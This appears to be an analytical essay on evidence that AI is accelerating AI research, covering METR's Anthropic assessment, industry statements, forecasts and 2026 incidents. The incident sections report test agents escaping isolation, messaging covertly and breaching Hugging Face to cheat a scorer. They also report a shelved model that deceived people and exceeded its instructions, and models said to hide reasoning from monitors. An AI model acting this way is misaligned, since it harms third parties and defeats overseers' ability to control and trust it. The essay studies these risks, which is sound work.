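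Part of the evidence is METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

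The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it is.

The unreleased models make a large difference to the result. With them included, it is hard to maintain that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise stayed the same. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue this.

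### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A faster pace is evidence of self-improvement only if AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR based this figure on judgement and called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

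Epoch AI's index also began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, when AI could do very little research. The most likely cause was a change in training methods, so a rise of 1.9 times could come from people's ideas rather than from AI. METR may have been able to rule this out, but readers can't check, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The stated aim was to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and noted where redactions mattered, but it conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

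Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. One plausible justification for the redactions is that details of how to speed up research could make the race between companies worse. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason contributed.

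Staff opinion is a poor substitute for the missing evidence. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and had noted that people are bad at estimating such speedups. Programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

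Still, doubling overall progress would require a much larger speed-up in research labour, about tenfold by Cotra's estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capability depends on both training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. The tenfold estimate also allows for the easy ideas that researchers have already used up.

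The labour speed-up of ten is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but the calculation is too sensitive to its inputs for the agreement to mean much. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 2.5-fold, the rates used earlier, doubling the overall pace would require efficiency to improve 3.8 times as fast, which would take a 14-fold labour speed-up. The labour speed-up falls to about three with METR's lower figure for the overall pace, 1.3 times, and rises to about 42 with its upper figure, 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts, calls the estimate very uncertain.

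Cotra also argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. That counts against the scenario in the last row of the table, where ideas run short. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, and a limit such as scarce chips might not be obvious until research ran into it.

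### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, includes a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI rather than faster growth in compute or some other input.

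According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, but said that a factor of two or more seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

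At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public, that it might be about to meet the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

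The policy allows for that, since it requires only an expectation. It makes sense for a warning to come before the event. But a forecast by the company that will profit from the models is weaker evidence than a measurement, and the forecast may appeal to investors. Companies face legal penalties for misleading investors, which is some reason to take the forecast seriously.

### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI report

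Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026), by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but Decrypt reported that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate.

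At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than Anthropic's strict definition requires.

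The two statements may be compatible. In the middle row of the table, AI supplies a growing share of the labour while progress stays at the same pace, because its help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. If Google is in that situation, AI is a major factor in its progress, which would slow without it, but AI hasn't caused any acceleration. Google may also have sped up between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been speaking loosely in an interview. The October report deserves more weight because it formally assesses this question. It is also evidence against any claim that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

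On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human guidance, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Its next goal is a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to 龙 in *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Fortune notes that OpenAI also admitted it did not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement with aligned models.

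The definition of an intern does not specify how often the system has to succeed, so a company could meet this goal with a system that needs a lot of supervision, as human interns often do. A month later, OpenAI's agents still failed most four-to-eight-hour tasks when they worked without human help.

OpenAI's other figures mostly count activity. Between December 2025 and mid-August, the amount of text that agents produced for the median person in its research division grew 124-fold. In June, the agents' total running time overtook the researchers' working time. By August, each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal, and the company warned that agents did not account for all of the rise in experiments. It said such data is relatively easy to measure but may be hard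 to interpret.

### Why more code and experiments may not mean faster progress

Faster coding speeds up research only as far as the rest of the work allows, as in software development. If coding takes half of a researcher's week and each advance needs a fixed amount of coding and of other work, eliminating coding time could at most double the number of advances. In a discussion of a post by Kwa, the METR researcher, this reasoning is applied to Anthropic's figures on the growth of its code. If code output has more than doubled, either some of the extra code is less useful than the old code or code can partly replace the other work, for instance when a researcher tries every option instead of thinking about which is best. One participant found that easier coding made it possible to test more product ideas, but that good ideas turned up about as often as before.

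Experiments have the same problem, because researchers usually run the most promising ones first. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which the best ten each have a 20% chance of working and the rest each have a 2% chance. If it can test only ten, it should expect two successes. If AI lets it test all 100, it should expect 3.8, which is less than twice as many successes from ten times as many experiments. The experiments that Anthropic's researchers used to skip, because they weren't worth a day or two of work, are probably like the 90 less promising ideas.

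OpenAI's data show that its researchers increasingly used agents in every kind of research work from January to August, especially for writing code, technical help and monitoring runs. Deciding what to work on, or whether to continue a project, remained a very small part of what agents did. OpenAI warned that the tasks hardest to automate might take up more of its researchers' time and become the new bottleneck. If choosing good questions is the scarce skill, a company can produce many times more code and gain little. METR's finding that models still struggle to design useful evaluations suggests that this bottleneck is real for now.

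None of this undermines METR's main estimate, which is based on how good the models are, not how busy the researchers were. The estimate's weakness is that it covers well-specified tasks, and Epoch AI had already found that earlier acceleration might not extend to tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### What data would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would be of algorithmic efficiency. An outside evaluator could have a company train small models with its methods from several dates, using the same amount of compute each time to remove the effect of extra chips, and measure how much better the newer methods are. This would test the claim sharply, because at the growth rates above, better methods could explain all of a twofold acceleration only if efficiency were improving about 31-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Small models might miss methods that work only at large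 scale, so the evaluator would also need some larger runs.

A company could measure how much of the improvement is due to AI by randomly choosing which projects may use its newest model and which are limited to an older one, then having reviewers judge the results without knowing which model each project used. Companies would dislike withholding their newest model from some projects. Some developers dropped out of a METR trial because they did not want to work without AI, but researchers might object less to losing only the latest model.

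The same evaluator would also need to apply the same tests at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One company has an outside estimate of its pace, another has assessed itself and the third mostly reports how much work its agents do, so nobody knows whether the companies differ or have only measured different things. The tests should include open-ended research tasks that the companies have not seen.

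Some of the necessary evidence is in the redacted parts of METR's assessment. Anthropic could publish it once rivals had less to gain from it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it sooner and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company.

Even without new disclosures, the next few models will help show whether AI's effect on AI research is compounding, if evaluators can include the unreleased ones. After a one-time improvement in methods, the rate at which Anthropic's score rises would stay at its new, faster level or fall back towards the old one. If the effect is compounding, the rate should keep increasing. METR's data made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but they covered only one year of the faster pace, too short a period to show whether the pace is still increasing.

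## Incidents, and what company staff report

Incidents involving AI, like medical case reports about a single patient, can show that a problem can occur but not how common it is, because nobody has counted the cases where nothing went wrong. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cyber tests. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show which model behaves worse, since one may have taken many more tests than the other.

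The incidents of 2026 still matter to the argument about future models, because several of them involved models that the public had never used.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets for people to download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) described a break-in that an autonomous AI system had carried out from start to finish. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. The system had gained access to several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, but Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets.

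Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruders were its own models. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, and had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability. The tests were supposed to run in isolation, but the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat. They also used other people's credentials on four more services. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

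Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 records of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

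OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so no more than about 6% of them exchanged messages this way. But of the 533 agents using the message board during the attack, more than 90% joined in. A single rate of misbehavior for these models would therefore mean little, because whether an agent misbehaved depended so much on what it came across.

About 95% of the activity came from a newer, unreleased research prototype and 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. This suggests that the prototype was more dangerous, but it would be strong evidence only if OpenAI had run equal numbers of each model, and those numbers aren't available.

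Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the analysis. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, and finished in hours work that would usually have taken days.

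OpenAI took longer to notice. Its technical report says the alert that started its response came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. That alert concerned a separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected the two events the next day. The company's own timeline suggests a much longer delay than the minimum of one week that The Decoder counts between the first misbehaviour and OpenAI realising what had happened. According to OpenAI, agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May, and an internal team saw some of this that month. In late June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of some of its internal software. It made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

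OpenAI accepts that it could have responded earlier on the basis of some of these signals. It shut down the prototype and put it in restricted storage. It also paused some frontier training for two weeks, and restarted a large reinforcement learning run only on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It has since restricted network access, isolated risky code more strictly and extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

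OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after the breach, when it knew what to look for. Wijk and colleagues did not check the claim, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded assessing whether the safeguards and repairs work.

### A security failure or an unintended aim

Many people who work in security regard the breach as an ordinary failure. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, blames "OpenAI's sloppiness" and is not surprised that a system built for hacking hacked something. He cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI received warnings that its methods could lead to such an incident, and that its staff were unsurprised when one happened. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers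 said the attack was loud, relied on old techniques and should have been stopped. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, says OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told the same magazine that breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. The concern is that an agent given a narrow job did something its developers would have forbidden. He does not think the models had developed malicious goals.

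The records that came out in August support Hobbhahn. The instructions told each agent to use one particular flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, whereas Newport had written that circumventing restrictions was exactly what these systems were for. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway, partly from a general tendency to help other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group, which is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own score.

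Most of what the agents did, though, served the small goal of passing tasks that many of them had concluded were impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The agents put a great deal of effort into making their cheating look legitimate, but they were trying to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

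OpenAI traced the behaviour back to training. Over the training runs that contributed to the incident, models increasingly cheated and probed their surroundings, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Bengio and colleagues had warned of this mechanism in 2024. The breach is good evidence that this happens in practice and can have consequences outside a company. It is much weaker evidence for the hidden long-term goals that worry Hubinger, since the agents wrote quite openly about what they were doing.

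The agents tried to get out because of their training, and poor isolation let them succeed. Better isolation would probably have prevented this breach, but it works only while engineers are better at closing gaps than the model is at finding them. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than the box's builders. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have reported escapes similar to OpenAI's during their own internal tests.

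OpenAI also has some reassuring evidence from preliminary experiments. When it gave models the instructions and software that its customers get, their tendency to attack infrastructure during the same test fell by a factor of more than 100. If the original rate were 5%, a hundredfold drop would still leave 500 cases in a million runs, so a company that runs agents at very large scale would need other defences.

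Future incidents could show which explanation matters more. If carelessness was the main cause, breaches should become rarer as companies adopt basic precautions. If training keeps producing agents that will break rules to finish a task, breaches should continue in more capable models, even at careful companies.

The investigation has its own weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They caught the model making errors and uncritically adopting the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redaction important to their conclusions.

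### Models and findings that companies held back

In August OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its next model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety tests, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and launched the model as GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI had planned to launch that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and expected a major improvement, above all in working without human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without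 checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

A company built a more capable version of a model it already sold, and judged the new version too badly behaved to sell. Few cases fit the second premise so closely. But this is only one pair of models, and OpenAI had found the earlier step in the series, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, to be an improvement overall. A training mistake could explain the bad result just as well as greater capability could.

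The decision also counts somewhat against the third premise, because OpenAI's tests caught the problem before any customer had the model. But those tests could not prevent harm during development, and a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release had already harmed Hugging Face. Hobbhahn argues that public release is no longer the important barrier.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, and they say the public faces no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first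 half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The danger in this case comes from what a model can discover, not from any misbehaviour by the model, and anyone with a good enough model could make the same discovery. The companies point out that labs outside the US also do research. If the UK AI Security Institute's estimate for cyber tasks applied here, downloadable models would match today's best public ones in four to seven months, between April and July 2027. Matching the models that found the weaknesses could take longer, because those are stronger than the public ones. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI would finish moving their systems at about the time the risk began to spread, and many slower organisations would finish later.

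The statement names no algorithm and gives no method, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. The companies say the government's own announcement on 2 December referred to the same discoveries, which is some corroboration. The secrecy also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets before the government and the two companies coordinated what they said.

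### What staff tell reporters

People who work at AI companies have seen models that nobody else has. For the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that many employees no longer believe anyone can safely release the most powerful internal models. By their account, these models have become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and some hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy the monitors.

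The sources described a debate over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies and sell only products built on them. Some staff think the companies should stop training new models, while others think the problems can be fixed. Several said they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disputed in its reply that staff are worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training. It added that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

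Anonymous sources have been fairly reliable on the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed the attack only after the FBI had been told. OpenAI's own timeline later matched this account. Other Reuters sources, quoted by Platformer, described an agent that left notes about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. OpenAI's technical report then confirmed that agents had been leaving each other messages for months and sharing ways around the restrictions. The same sources' claim that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests is harder to confirm.

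Those claims were about events, which leave records, but whether anyone can release a model safely is a judgement, and good sources can be wrong about it. The sources may also be unrepresentative, because people with no complaint have little reason to call a journalist. If the two companies employed 10,000 people between them, a reporter could find 25 who held a view that only one employee in 400 shared. Most of the two dozen sources may also have heard about the same few tests, which would leave them with far fewer than two dozen independent pieces of evidence.

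Public statements by staff help correct for this. *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,171 employees signed, shows that worry is widespread, although its position is milder than that of Mills's most alarmed sources. Hubinger, who a year ago thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", wrote in September that development was quickly becoming "too fast for us to keep safe".

The claim about hidden reasoning is the most important and the hardest to check. OpenAI says that in the July incident, the models wrote very explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the scorer. If newer models conceal such reasoning, then within a few months companies have lost one of their main ways of catching misbehaviour. The UK AI Security Institute's finding that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee is consistent with the claim. But Mills's sources do not say which models they mean or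 how often those models hide their reasoning. A company could answer both questions without revealing how it trains its models.

### Whether the warnings are publicity

Some critics think companies warn about future models because the warnings make their products sound powerful. Their first example is often GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that this model could write convincing paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published only a much smaller version because, it said, people might use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention.

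OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It released larger versions in stages during the year. By August, two recent graduates had built and published a comparable model. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

The warning was therefore wrong about GPT-2, though spammers and fraudsters did start using later, better models. It may also have helped OpenAI commercially. A month after the announcement, the company, until then a nonprofit, set up a profit-making arm to raise money, and in July Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. But these events don't show that the researchers were insincere. Dario Amodei, who helped build GPT-2, left to co-found Anthropic and has kept giving similar warnings.

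Critics revived the charge after the Hugging Face breach. Egon Rinderer, an executive at the security company NinjaOne, told Cyber Daily that OpenAI had published "a marketing piece" that the press turned into a story about a sentient AI. The AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio, quoted by Bitdefender, objects to headlines about models that "went rogue" because they leave out OpenAI's decision to remove the safeguards and so make the company look blameless.

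Both complaints have some basis. OpenAI's first announcement stressed the "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" involved and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. A week later, according to Axios, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a quick rollout of the company's latest model. But the breach was poor advertising. Hugging Face disclosed it first, and OpenAI's technical report describes a series of alerts that the company's staff missed or underestimated. OpenAI also issued its statement on GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal broke the story.

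Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own precautions were good enough to continue. Both companies were preparing to list on the stock market at the time, which makes their motives harder to judge. Anthropic would have had little reason to reassure investors if frightening them were good for business. A company probably gains most by persuading people that AI is dangerous in general but that it handles its own models safely.

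By late November Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq. Mills reports that Amodei used the listing to repeat the argument for pacing the development of frontier models. Such a warning could impress investors with the technology's power or worry them about lost revenue from a slower pace, so it is weak evidence about either the danger or Amodei's motives.

Warnings deserve more weight when the company giving them also makes sacrifices. OpenAI gave up a product launch about a month before it was due and paused training while competing with Anthropic. Both companies are making an expensive change to their systems earlier than planned. These decisions are hard to explain as advertising, although fear of lawsuits might also explain some of them.

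Individuals have sometimes risked more, relative to what they had. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI over its approach to safety and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. He kept them because OpenAI dropped the condition once it became public, but he could not have known it would do so when he refused. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were giving much the same warnings before any company was selling chatbots.

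A person who gives up money for a belief is probably sincere but may still be mistaken. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. Outsiders can test such claims only if they can see the evidence. Chan says evaluators depend on companies to grant access voluntarily and so "have to stay on their good side". METR has called for independent investigations of incidents in which AI agents misbehave. OpenAI allowed one after the Hugging Face breach but helped decide which questions the investigators could ask.

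## Forecasts, their record, and surveys of experts

How soon preparation has to start depends on when more dangerous models will arrive. Forecasters usually begin with a trend and count the doublings between its present value and a target. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours among public models in November 2026. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings longer. An 80% horizon is typically a fifth to a tenth as long as a 50% one, so the same model might have an 80% horizon of about four hours. Counting from METR's November results, models would reach a working month on these dates:

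| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success, 27 hours | 9.5 months (September 2027) | 18 months (mid-2028) |
| 80% success, 4 hours | 19 months (mid-2028) | 38 months (early 2030) |

Someone who insists on 80% reliability but expects fast growth gets almost the same date as someone who accepts 50% and expects slow growth.

### What the dates assume

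If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, a forecast date would move by one doubling time. The growth rate is a bigger problem. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, so 27 hours a year later implies a doubling about every five months, not every 3.6. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, and the new tasks may give lower horizons than the old ones. At five months per doubling, models would reach a horizon of one working month around the end of 2027. Growth could also slow if companies run short of chips or money, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

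The dates also depend on the assumption that a month-long task is a longer version of a day-long one, which Cotra (2026) doubts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. People can hardly divide a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the ones before it, but they can divide a month-long project fairly easily. If all long projects could be divided this way, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

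Nobody knows which horizon would make a model dangerous, or even which one would let it replace programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) calls this a huge weakness of the method and suspects that no finite horizon may be enough. *METR Time Horizons* suggested in early 2026 that AI would about double the speed of companies' research once models had six-month horizons, or about 1,000 hours. But METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had already doubled, mostly because of AI, when the best public models had 27-hour horizons. Anthropic's internal models would have to be about 19 months ahead of the public ones to have six-month horizons. If METR's uncertain estimate is right, AI began to speed up research much earlier than the horizon-based forecast implied.

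### How past forecasts have turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on short-term questions. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers, and both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three about benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

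The participants were too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they did not simply expect too little of technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't clearly beat the algorithm either. This gives some support to extrapolating from trends, although the institute says the algorithm did well partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. Accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with how much long-term risk people expected. The sceptics' failure to foresee AI's progress is therefore little evidence that the most worried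 forecasters are right about catastrophe.

Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might automate its own development and reach superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which one year of the scenario would take about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to about 75%.

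The individual predictions behind that average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. A critic quoted on the website Second Thoughts objects that the 65% figure mostly reflects things like benchmark scores and data centres. The graders themselves estimated that AI's boost to software research had reached only 17% of the predicted level.

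Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own work, but averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given them a higher score, 75%. *AI 2027* also described a faster scenario than its authors' median forecasts, though they considered 2027 the most likely single year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested thinking of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", so reality should usually turn out slower.

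Kokotajlo's dates have moved back and forth. While the group was writing *AI 2027*, his median for an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for automated coding then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected a harder milestone, the automation of research, in 2027. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but people can't plan precisely around dates that shift by a year within months.

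Forecasts of time horizons have been closer. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but slower than the fastest case, in which models would already have had eight-hour horizons. He cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. METR's latest doubling time is much shorter, at about 110 days, but the growth from Claude Opus 4.5 to the 27-hour figure implies about 155 days, close to Greenblatt's estimate.

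Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. The horizon is now four hours and would have to double every two and a half months to reach that length in time, so his doubt still looks reasonable.

In January 2026 Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. In March, after METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is far closer to the January forecast, though the comparison is imperfect because Cotra was predicting results on METR's older kind of task. Cotra seems to have overcorrected in March. The 12-hour estimate had an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours and later proved to depend heavily on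 a few problems, although Cotra also had other reasons for the change, including agents that had built a web browser and a C compiler.

*METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown that has not appeared in 50% horizons, but the prediction may prove partly right for 80% horizons. Commenters on the post pointed out that growth in 80% horizons had returned to roughly its earlier, slower rate after OpenAI's o3, which fits the slow improvement in reliability in OpenAI's own records.

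Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that this meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The prediction looks much better for mathematics than for open-ended research, where models still struggle to design a useful evaluation.

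AI researcher Richard Ngo predicted that unevenness in *Big Picture AI Safety*, a series of interviews from 2023 and early 2024. He expected AI to publish theoretical physics papers before it could work autonomously for a month. AI has since produced proofs of famous conjectures, but its measured time horizon is still about a day.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The *AI 2027* forecasters now expect something close to their original dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

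Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's assessment of Anthropic. They calculate that if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That matches 2 to the power 0.8. The same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.4 across METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3. In August, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' forecasting model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate is too high. They mostly blame the model, but could not establish what was wrong with it.

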